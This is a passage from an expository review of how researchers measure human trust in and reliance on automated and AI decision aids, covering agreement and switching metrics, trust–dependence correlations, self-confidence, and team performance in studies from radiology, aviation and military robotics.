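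Verification is how often the operator checks the machine's work, for example by opening the thermal image behind a label. More checking usually counts as less trust. This fits a result in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI. But checking also depends on the time and effort it takes. Some experimenters add a penalty, such as 30 seconds for each check, and operators may then check less without trusting the machine any more. Operators with little else to do can also start checking routinely, even when they trust the machine.

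### Fast decisions and slow responses

Researchers interpret both fast decisions and slow responses to alarms as signs of trust. The two interpretations rest on different assumptions about what the operator is doing before responding.

Decision time starts when the machine makes a recommendation. An operator who trusts the machine is expected to accept quickly, while one who doesn't is expected to consider the alternatives first. Response time starts with an event, such as an alarm on a task that the automation was handling. An operator who trusted the automation may have stopped paying attention to that task, so she needs longer to work out what is happening and act.

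When an alarm is also a recommendation, the same delay can be scored as decision time or response time. Suppose a threat detector sounds and the operator takes six seconds to act instead of her usual three. A researcher who calls this decision time could conclude that she doubted the detector, while one who calls it response time could conclude that she had trusted the system too much to keep watch. The delay alone isn't enough to tell which is right. It would help to know where she was looking when the alarm sounded, and whether she spent the six seconds checking the alarm or finishing something else.

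Kohn and colleagues report mixed evidence that trust affects response time, and some researchers advise caution in using it to measure trust. Decision time is not much more reliable, because people also decide quickly when a case is easy or a deadline is close.

### The same agreement with different errors

None of the rates so far depends on whether the machine was right. Suppose it was wrong in 20 of the 100 trials. Operator A accepts 72 of the 80 right outputs and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Operator B accepts all 80 right outputs and 7 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the machine 87 times, but A rejects 25% of its errors and B rejects 65%. An operator who accepted 87 outputs at random would reject 13% of the errors on average, so A does not do much better than chance.

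Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two things that agreement combines: the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, which they call reliance, and the person's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. They compare people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and calculate how much of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely and how much from failing to tell good recommendations from bad. By this definition, A and B rely on the machine equally and differ only in how well they discriminate.

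A natural score for appropriate reliance is the share of trials in which the operator accepts a correct output or rejects a wrong one. Operator A scores 77 out of 100 (72 + 5) and Operator B scores 93 (80 + 13). But someone who accepts everything without looking scores 80, which is higher than A. When a machine is usually right, this score can rise just because people accept more of its outputs.

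This may be what happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice with and without explanations in words. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, participants overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. It is safer to report both the share of wrong outputs accepted and the share of right outputs rejected. These are 75% and 10% for A, and 35% and 0% for B.

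### Comparing the final answer with the unaided one

The two shares still don't show whether the machine changed anyone's mind. B accepted seven wrong outputs, but he might have made the same seven mistakes without the machine. To find out, the researcher has to record B's answer before B sees the machine's.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and identifies three approaches. Ten studies take the "traditional" view, which compares the person's final decision with the machine's advice and the correct answer. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, which also uses the person's unaided answer and looks at what people do when that answer differs from the machine's advice. The remaining two take the "dominance" view, which also uses the unaided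 answer but includes cases where the two agree, and measures whether the advice left the person better or worse off.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. If someone says "fake", the AI says "fake", and the person says "fake" again, there is no way to tell whom they relied on. The remaining four give two scores:

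relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals to switch to wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect operator would score 1 on each. The next table shows B's scores under two possible histories. In both histories, his first answer was wrong on 10 of the 80 trials in which the machine was right, and he switched to its answer every time. In history 1, he made the seven errors himself before seeing the machine's output. In history 2, his first answer was right on all 20 trials in which the machine was wrong, but he then changed seven of those answers to match the machine's.

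| Measure | Needs the unaided answer? | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | No | 87/100 = 0.87 | 87/100 = 0.87 |
| Wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs | No | 7/20 = 0.35 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| Right outputs rejected / right outputs | No | 0/80 = 0 | 0/80 = 0 |
| Switch fraction | Yes | 10/23 = 0.43 | 17/30 = 0.57 |
| RAIR | Yes | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| RSR | Yes | 13/13 = 1.00 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
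| Right final answers after initial disagreement / initial disagreements | Yes | 23/23 = 1.00 | 23/30 = 0.77 |

B's final answers are identical in the two histories, so measures that don't use his first answers have the same values in both. But the machine misled him seven times in history 2 and never in history 1.

"Over-reliance" can mean either kind of measure. Raees and Papangelis define it in their main text as accepting wrong advice, regardless of the person's first answer. In their appendix, they define it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. B's over-reliance in history 1 would be 0.35 on the first definition and 0 on the second. A reader comparing two studies has to check which formula each used.

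For numerical answers there is a similar measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If an operator first counts 10 vehicles, the machine counts 20, and she then revises her count to 16, the weight she gave the machine's count is 0.6. The weight is undefined when her first count equals the machine's.

Small denominators are a practical problem for all scores that use initial disagreement. B's RAIR uses only 10 of his 100 trials, and a more skilled operator might produce only two or three. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. To get enough useful disagreements, they chose reviews for which half of the advice was wrong. As a result, the participants experienced a much less accurate AI than the one the researchers had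 built.

Half of the participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 39%, against 30% for those without this explanation, while RSR (69% against 72%) and ratings of trust hardly changed. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not simply make people follow the AI more often, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. This is plausible, but their figures are uncertain enough that RSR could have fallen by about 10 points, as much as RAIR rose.

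In another experiment, the two scores moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Averaging the two scores would have hidden that participants accepted more good advice but also more bad advice.

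Every measure of appropriate reliance also requires the researcher to know which outputs were wrong. This is easy in an experiment, but in real surveillance the researcher may find out weeks later or never. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have developed these measures mostly for classification tasks with a fixed right answer, whereas generative AI tasks often have no such answer. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so there is little evidence on how the measures perform with experts.

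### What asking first does to the task

In 20 of the 22 studies, operators gave an answer before seeing the AI's. This changes the task, because they then have an answer to defend.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that flagged the findings it classified as present. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it.

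Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, and those who answered first reported 65%. With so few participants, this modest gap only just met the researchers' lenient standard of significance (p = 0.07, with a cutoff of 0.1). They also found signs that answering first protected people from the AI's errors. On findings where they expected radiologists to agree about the truth, those who answered first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) but slightly less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%).

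The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, a switch fraction of about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's 89% of the time. A reader could infer heavy reliance from the agreement rate alone, or almost none from the switch fraction alone. The agreement rate is weaker evidence of reliance than it appears, because the AI flagged only 11% of the findings, and a radiologist who left every answer on the default "no" would have matched it just as often.

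To the researchers' surprise, answering first did not take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But those who answered first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

A test in which people answer first may therefore underestimate how much they will follow the machine when its output is on screen from the start, as it was in the satellite study. Asking for a first answer on only some trials would disturb the task less but yield very little data. If a researcher asked for one on ten of the 100 trials in the example, only about two of those ten would contain a machine error.

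## Whether people who report more trust depend more on the machine

Researchers use both ratings and behaviour to measure trust, so the two should agree. If trust makes people depend on a machine, those who report more trust should generally follow it more often. Lee and See expected a fairly loose connection, and wrote that trust guides reliance but does not determine it.

### The average correlation

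In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of how trust and dependence correlate across people. They found that the correlation was low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The review originated in a chapter of Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, and that chapter lists the individual correlations.

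Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of its parent society for papers on trust together with dependence, compliance or reliance. A paper had to measure trust with a questionnaire and dependence by behavior, either turning the automation on or agreeing with it. Patton excluded papers that inferred dependence from accuracy, as well as many others that did not report the necessary statistics. Patton separately averaged studies of how much people looked at the machine, for which the correlation was stronger and negative (-0.31).

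This left 25 correlations from ten papers, ranging from -0.23 to 0.71 with an average of 0.15. Squaring the average shows that trust and dependence share about 2% of their variance. If both were normally distributed, then in a random pair of people, the one who reported more trust would also depend more on the machine about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The next table sorts Patton's 25 correlations by the behaviour that the original researchers counted. The averages are unweighted.

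| Behaviour | Number of correlations | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 10 | -0.22 to 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Reliance | 9 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Turning the automation on | 6 | -0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 |

The chapter gives the overall correlation as 0.15 in its results and 0.13 in its discussion, and a later chapter gives it as 0.11. The earlier chapter also calls 0.15 a weighted average, but weighting the 25 correlations by sample size gives about 0.165, and the plain average is 0.145. These differences hardly matter, because all of the values imply a shared variance of between 1% and 3%.

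A bigger concern is that the 25 correlations are not independent. Five come from one paper, with sample sizes of 360, 360, 120, 120 and 120. The three smaller samples add up to 360, so the same 360 people are probably counted three times. These five correlations carry half of the total weight, and without them the weighted average falls to 0.10. Another paper supplies four correlations, each with a sample size of 98. Two correlations, including the highest, come from samples of six people. With six people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about -0.24 to 0.97.

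Selective reporting may also have raised the average. Patton mentions a paper that reported the size of its significant correlation between trust and reliance but not the size of its non-significant correlation between trust and compliance, so the review could include only the first.

Random error has the opposite effect, and here it comes from both measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of trust scores that is not noise × share of dependence scores that is not noise)

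If half of the variation in each measure were noise, the observed correlation would be half the true one, so an observed correlation of 0.15 would mean a true one of 0.30. Trust would still account for only 9% of the variation in dependence, so noise alone is unlikely to be hiding a strong relationship.

The correlation can also depend on which decision the researcher examines. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who reported more trust in an AI accepted more of its wrong answers about the source of carbohydrates. But their trust did not correlate significantly with how often they followed the AI on the overall decision, whether the AI was right or wrong.

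Studies that measure both trust and reliance by questionnaire tend to give more encouraging results. *When To Seek Help* (2024) fits a straight line in which each extra point of reported trust goes with an extra 0.63 points of reported reliance. This shows that people's answers about trust and reliance are consistent with each other, but people might not behave the way they answer.

### Seventeen Army aviators

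The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory has studied whether experienced pilots who report more trust in automation also rely on it more. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 active-duty aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, four simulator trials of about five minutes each. In each trial, the aviators monitored systems, handled communications, tracked a target and managed resources at the same time.

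Automation was available for every task. It was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Pilots could turn it on unprompted, which the researchers call delegation, or in response to a prompt that appeared when performance dropped too low, which they call compliance. They define reliance as the time the automation was on, whereas the term usually means leaving a machine alone when it raises no alert. Their measure would include time when a pilot was too busy to turn the automation off. The simulator could also force a handover to the automation, and if it did so in these trials, some of the measured reliance was not the pilot's choice.

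Before the trials, the pilots answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they filled in the twelve-item checklist about the system they had just used. Pilots who reported a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave higher checklist scores (p = 0.047), but neither score predicted what they did.

| Behaviour | General trust | Checklist score | What did predict it |
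|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | p = 0.738 | p = 0.990 | Type of task |
| Compliance | p = 0.716 | p = 0.386 | Workload |
| Reliance (time switched on) | p > 0.48 | p > 0.48 | Delegation and, less strongly, compliance |

The 17 pilots completed 68 trials in total. They delegated resource management in 59 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, which makes them natural tasks to hand over. Pilots rated their workload on a slider during the trials. Their ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not.

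The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much the pilots used it. Ranes and her co-authors suggest that the pilots considered both 70% and 90% good enough. Five minutes, with four tasks to do, may instead have been too short for them to notice the difference.

The effects of workload and task type were large enough to detect even in this small study, but its failure to find an effect of trust is much weaker evidence. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation between trust and use were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Four trials per pilot give some information about how each pilot changed, but add little about the differences between pilots. The result is therefore compatible with no relationship, with Patton's average of 0.15, and with a moderately strong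 relationship.

The order of events may also have mattered. The pilots filled in the checklist after each trial, so their answers could reflect what had happened while they used the automation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) has a better design in this respect, because it relates the trust people report after one problem to whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next.

Ranes and her co-authors call their result a "belief-behavior gap" and recommend developing measures of trust that capture behaviour rather than belief. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, also prefer behaviour, because a radiographer's diagnosis matters more to the patient than the radiographer's opinion of the software. That is a good reason to measure dependence, but if trust is an attitude, a low correlation with behaviour does not justify calling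 the behaviour trust. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 89 participants estimated the proportions of two colours, saw a machine's estimate, and then estimated again. Averaging the two estimates best explained most people's second answers. Someone who routinely averages will seem to trust the machine to a certain degree, but may simply be doing it out of habit.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

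One reason for the low correlation is that an operator has to choose between the machine and herself. Lee and Moray's theory, which led them to ask about self-confidence as well as trust, can be written as a rule:

use the automation if trust − self-confidence > 0

Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, make a weaker claim, that people whose self-confidence exceeds their trust will often not use the automation. Suppose that one operator rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 9, while another rates his trust at 4 and his self-confidence at 2. She will work by hand and he will use the machine, although she trusts it more. In a group with many such pairs, trust alone will be a poor predictor of who uses the machine.

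Patton tested the rule in three experiments. In the first, 155 undergraduates matched package codes while dispatching trucks as they filled up. An aid told them when to dispatch and was right 13 times out of 15. After trying the task with and without the aid, they chose twice whether to have it on. Those who never chose it trusted it less than the others, but those who chose it once and those who chose it twice reported similar trust. Self-confidence differed across all three groups and was lowest among those who chose the aid both times.

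The rule did not hold literally. On ten-point scales, participants rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on average, yet they turned the aid on in more than half of their choices. This may be because a 6 for trust and a 6 for self-confidence do not mean the same thing, so people need not start using the aid exactly when the two ratings are equal. Participants may also have been willing to turn the aid on because it only gave advice, which they did not have to follow.

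Patton's third experiment, with 86 people after exclusions, shows more clearly how use of an aid can change without a change in trust. Participants had to find one hostile ship among 2, 15 or 28 ships on a screen, and could turn on an aid that highlighted suspect ships. The table gives two averages for 15 ships because two groups were tested with that number.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
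| Aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Average trust | 3.20 | 3.21 and 3.34 | 3.49 |
| Average self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 and 2.31 | 2.17 |

Use of the aid nearly doubled while trust in it barely changed and people's confidence in managing without it fell. Over the whole experiment, use correlated with trust at 0.12, with self-confidence at -0.28, and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.32. That difference accounts for about 10% of the variation in use, but self-confidence alone accounts for about 8%, so adding trust improves the prediction only slightly. When Patton added the number of ships to the statistical model, self-confidence still predicted use but trust no longer did.

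A test of skill cannot replace the question about self-confidence. In Patton's second experiment, with 50 people doing a similar ship task, accuracy without the aid had almost no correlation (0.007) with choosing to use it. People seem to act on how good they think they are, and they often misjudge their own skill.

Patton also cites a 2019 study by Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer in which trust affected reliance and self-confidence did not, which is evidence against giving self-confidence the main role. Their aid was always present, whereas Patton's participants decided whether to turn one on. Self-confidence may matter more when an operator decides whether to get help than when she decides whether to accept advice already on the screen.

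### Workload, risk and a lack of alternatives

A heavier workload may lower people's trust in a machine while making them depend on it more. Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on automation as their tasks became harder, presumably because they could not keep up otherwise. Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed, and found that trust in the tool fell as workload increased. However, Patton found only three usable experiments that varied workload and measured both trust and dependence, and their results conflicted on both.

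Risk also affects behaviour separately from trust, as in the model of Mayer and colleagues. *The importance of incorporating risk into human-automation trust* reviews the small body of research on this and reports that both the presence of risk in a situation and people's perception of it change how they behave towards automation.

Low stakes may explain part of the weak correlation. If little depends on a decision, participants can follow the machine out of curiosity or to finish sooner. A student who earns the same course credit whatever they decide is hardly vulnerable in Lee and See's sense. Experiments with real stakes could find a stronger correlation, though few researchers have tested this.

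Sometimes people depend on a machine they distrust because the alternatives are worse. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education. The researchers interviewed eight computer science graduate students for an hour or more each, and had them compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants and lecturers, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They were sceptical of AI, mentioning its invented facts and poor mathematics, but used it heavily because it was private and always available. One student said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

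Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Their eight interviews can show that the two sometimes diverge, but not how often. The students also described their own use, which the study didn't record. Hours of use can overstate dependence, because a student may consult an AI often but check its answers against a textbook before accepting them.

How hard an answer is to check also affects how often people verify it, whatever their level of trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants rated their trust in an AI and separately reported how they had used it. The options included looking at its suggestion and then verifying it, and always choosing its suggestion. When the AI is right, both habits lead to the same final answer.

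### When the machine gets better

Evidence for a closer connection comes from experiments that vary the machine's reliability. When automation becomes more reliable, people usually report more trust in it and also depend on it more. Patton found this pattern consistently in these studies, including one that changed only how reliable people believed the automation to be. Patton and Wickens report that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, though this comparison depends on how ratings and behaviour are put on the same scale.

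This can be true even if trust and dependence are unrelated across people. The table shows four imaginary operators who use the satellite system from the earlier example, first when it is right 67% of the time and then when it is right 84%. They rate their trust from 1 to 7.

| Operator | Trust at 67% | Labels accepted at 67% | Trust at 84% | Labels accepted at 84% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 70% | 4 | 85% |
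| B | 4 | 60% | 5 | 75% |
| C | 5 | 60% | 6 | 75% |
| D | 6 | 70% | 7 | 85% |

Within either column pair, the correlation between trust and acceptance is zero. A and D accept the same number of labels, although at 67% D reports twice as much trust as A. But when the system improves, all four trust it one point more and accept 15 percentage points more of its labels. The averages alone would therefore show trust and dependence rising together.

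Operators differ in ways that stay much the same when the machine changes. One person gives high ratings to everything, another is confident in her own eyesight, and a third dislikes checking. These differences weaken the correlation across people, but largely cancel out when a researcher compares each person with herself. Pooling all eight pairs of numbers gives a correlation of 0.34, which describes neither the operators nor the effect of improving the system.

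A strong correlation between reported trust and behaviour across conditions might justify using behaviour to tell which of two designs people trust more. It would not show which of two operators trusts a given design more, nor would it make a trust questionnaire a good way to select operators.

It also does not show that trust causes dependence. People could notice that the machine has improved, which could separately raise their trust ratings and change their behaviour. Dependence could also affect trust. *How Can I Trust You*, a study of automated driving, describes a loop in which a driver's view of how well the automation performs affects her trust, her trust affects how she uses it, and using it gives her more experience on which to base her view.

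Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The researcher estimates how much the machine's errors change trust, and how much trust changes behaviour when the error rate is held constant. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect. Suppose that extra false alarms lower trust by 2 points, and that each point of trust raises compliance by 4 percentage points at a given false-alarm rate. The indirect effect is then a fall of 8 percentage points in compliance. If compliance fell by 20 percentage points in total, 40% of the effect would pass through trust.

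*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey et al., 2017) applied this method to 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. The system was 90% or 60% reliable, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. False alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, and misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Trust partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured trust having no role in the effect of misses on reliance.

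Chancey and colleagues propose that trust matters only when the operator has a noticeable choice to make and something to lose. An alarm presents her with such a choice, whereas silence lets her carry on with what she was doing. The second condition is supported by their finding that specific components of trust mediated the effects of false alarms only in the high-risk group. Their proposal would help explain why correlations vary so much between studies, and it suggests that compliance under risk may be a better behavioural sign of trust than reliance is. In Patton's list, however, the correlations with reliance were slightly higher than those with compliance.

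The mediation result also has a weakness, because experimenters randomly assign the false-alarm rate but only measure trust. If confident operators both distrust the alarm and ignore it, their self-confidence could produce some of the apparent effect of trust. A stronger test would change trust without changing the machine's errors, for example by giving people different accounts of its design.

Reported trust and dependence do not always change together when a machine's reliability changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the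 rest. Trust ratings, collected every ten trials, stayed flat in both groups. But when participants disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. These trends were small, and neither was significant by itself, although the difference between them was.

Participants may have had too little feedback to notice that the aid's reliability was changing, although *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes a similar experiment in which people learned immediately how they had done and their trust still did not follow the changes in reliability.

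The way Holland and colleagues scored dependence may explain how it could change without a change in trust. A perfect aid disagrees with a person only when she is wrong, and she is often unsure of those answers and willing to switch. An aid that is right half the time also disagrees with many of her correct answers, including some she is sure of, so she will switch less often even if her attitude to the aid is the same.

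## Team performance as a sign of trust

A team's score is less direct evidence of trust than the operator's clicks, because a researcher has to infer from it how often the operator used the machine, and then why. The first inference can work if the machine is much better than the person. Suppose a program labels 95% of a set of images correctly and an analyst working alone labels 60% correctly. If together they label 94% correctly, the analyst has almost certainly been using the program.

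To infer trust from a team's score, a researcher has to know how well the person and the machine each do alone on the same task, and the gap between them has to be large. The person must be free to ignore the machine, because otherwise a good score reflects only the machine's performance. The machine should also affect the score only through the answers the person takes from it. If it also saves an image analyst time, for example, she may do better on the images she labels herself.

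### Working back from the score

A simple model makes the inference exact. On each trial, the person either defers to the machine or gives her own answer, and her choice has nothing to do with whether the machine is right on that trial. Let a be the machine's accuracy, h the person's unaided accuracy, and r the share of trials on which she defers. She is right with probability a when she defers and h when she doesn't, so the team's accuracy P is:

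P = r·a + (1 − r)·h

Solving for r gives:

r = (P − h) / (a − h)

| Team accuracy (P) | Machine alone (a) | Person alone (h) | Share deferred (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70 |
| 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 / 0, undefined |

The first two operators use the same machine and get the same score, but the first defers on 70% of trials and the second on 40%. A researcher who assumed both had an unaided accuracy of 0.70 would mistake the second operator's skill for trust. In the last row, the score is 0.84 however often the operator defers, so it contains no information about r.

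*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment on how incentives affect people who work with AI, reports a result close to the last row. On tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, team accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.61 in all three conditions, while measured reliance ranged from 0.18 to 0.49.

If a and h differ only slightly, the estimate of r is imprecise. A score of 0.84 from 100 trials has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Dividing by the gap between a and h gives a margin of error for r of about 36 points when the gap is 0.20 and 72 points when it is 0.10. These margins don't include any error in the estimate of h.

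### When people choose which answers to take

People usually have some idea of when the machine is likely to be wrong, so they don't defer at random. Suppose the first operator in the table faces trials with only two possible answers, and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. In 100 trials, she and the machine will on average both be right 63 times and both be wrong three times. They disagree on the other 34, where the machine is right 27 times and she is right seven times.

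To score 84, she has to settle 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. She could recognise all seven of the machine's errors and follow it on 14 of the other 27 disagreements, which means following it in 41% of all disagreements. Or she could follow it on all seven errors and on 21 of the other 27, which means following it in 82%. The simple model's estimate of 70% is only one possibility between the two.

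In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) work out the general limits on the agreement rate for tasks with two possible answers. If the AI and the team are both 70% accurate, the agreement rate can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

The limits are narrower for a better machine. With an AI that is 90% accurate, a team can beat the AI only if its decisions match the AI's more than 80% of the time. A very high score therefore shows that the team mostly agreed with a very accurate machine, but not that anyone deferred to it, because a skilled operator would have given many of the same answers alone.

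If people defer at random, as the simple model assumes, the team's score P must lie between the human's score h and the machine's score a. Selective deference can take P outside that range. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%.

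Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. Entering these figures in the formula gives an r of about 1.5 for GPT-4o and about -1 for Llama, but a share of trials must be between 0 and 1. The participants also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than choosing between two finished answers.

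Team performance is a better sign of trust when the AI only gives advice. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an earlier dataset of 1,621 people, in which some worked alone and others saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not talk to it. The gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, and people with the AI did worse than people alone on every item it got wrong. But participants differed in their own judgement at least as much as in their tendency to defer, so a high individual score could come from good judgement or from deferring to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also expect the scores to shift if the AI's error rate changes.

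Comparing team scores before and after an upgrade is also a risky way to measure trust. In the mathematical model of *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), team accuracy depends on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two. A more capable AI can make the team less accurate, so a lower score after an upgrade does not necessarily mean that people trust the new version less.

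### What counts as performance

Accuracy is the easiest kind of performance to model, but a team that operates robots or drones must do more than answer correctly. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) reviewed the metrics in use, found no agreed set, and sorted the metrics into four classes by function.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
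| Efficiency | Decision accuracy, mental workload, false alarms, collisions |
| Timing | Completion time, time in manual and autonomous operation, mean time between interventions |
| Mission | Task success, area covered, resources used up, trust |
| Safety | Risk to people, fatigue, stress, situation awareness |

Damacharla and colleagues put trust in the mission class of measures, alongside area covered. They also describe inferring trust from robot attention demand, which is the fraction of task time that a person spends interacting with a robot. Its inverse, fan-out, is the number of similar robots that one person can handle. An operator who spends 15 seconds of every minute on one robot has an attention demand of 0.25 and a fan-out of four. Damacharla and colleagues take higher demand to mean lower trust. But attention demand would also rise if the robot often got stuck or the controller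 was clumsy, even if the operator's trust hadn't changed.

### Gunnery with robotic vehicles

The US Army Research Laboratory has collected both performance scores and trust ratings from crews that operate armed robotic vehicles. The performance scores came from the Army's standard gunnery score sheet. In each engagement, a crew earns points for destroying targets quickly and loses points for safety or procedural mistakes. The maximum score is 100, and a crew needs at least 70 to qualify. The sheet does not record how much the crew used the automation.

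Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, tested pairs of cadets from the US Military Academy in a simulator that ran the software of a real prototype, the Wingman. One cadet in each pair drove the robotic vehicle and the other was its gunner. The vehicle could drive itself between waypoints and keep its weapon aimed at a target, but the gunner decided when to fire. A retired master gunner from the research team acted as commander. After five minutes of training and a practice run, each pair did two exercises of five engagements. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for the standard 50 seconds in the second. The final data covered 12 pairs, or 24 of the 48 people recruited.

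*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a live-fire experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. After training in simulation and in the field, eight soldiers drove robotic combat vehicles and fired their weapons from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. Four crews took part in the scored gunnery.

| | Wingman simulation | Fort Carson |
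|---|---|---|
| Crews | 12 pairs of cadets | 4 crews of soldiers |
| Engagements scoring 70 or more | 58 of 120 (48%) | 23 of 28 (82%) |
| Average trust ratings, from 1 to 7 | Above 5 for the automated driving; 4.4 (gunners) and 4.6 (drivers) for the automated weapon | 1.6 (drivers) and 3.5 (gunners) for how trustworthy the vehicle was |

The cadets usually failed to qualify but reported moderate to fairly high trust, while the soldiers usually qualified but reported low trust. Anyone who inferred trust from the scores would have wrongly concluded that the soldiers had more of it.

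At Fort Carson, the soldiers seem to have done well partly by not using the automation. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology. In the model's terms, h was high and r was low. They had good reasons for caution, because the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and a safety limit on their speed in autonomous mode. Lack of training, rather than lack of trust, could easily explain the cadets' low scores, since crews of ordinary armoured vehicles train for six months before they have to qualify.

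The two experiments are only loosely comparable. They differed in their participants, training, equipment and danger, and their trust questions were not identical. Neither measured how well the crew or the machine would have done alone, so r cannot be calculated. In the Fort Carson experiment, one inexperienced crew qualified in only three of its seven engagements, while the other three crews missed only one between them. But the Fort Carson paper averages its trust ratings by role rather than by crew, so it does not show whether the weakest crew trusted the vehicle least.

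Schaefer and colleagues compared crews and found that, in the second exercise, pairs that hit their targets sooner reported more trust in the automated weapon (the correlation between time and trust was -0.627). They call this significant but report a p-value of 0.060, whereas a correlation of that size from 12 pairs should have a p-value of about 0.03. Either way, the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.08 to -0.88. The cadets rated their trust after the exercise, and the researchers conclude that success with the weapon drove trust in it. If so, performance affected trust rather than the reverse.

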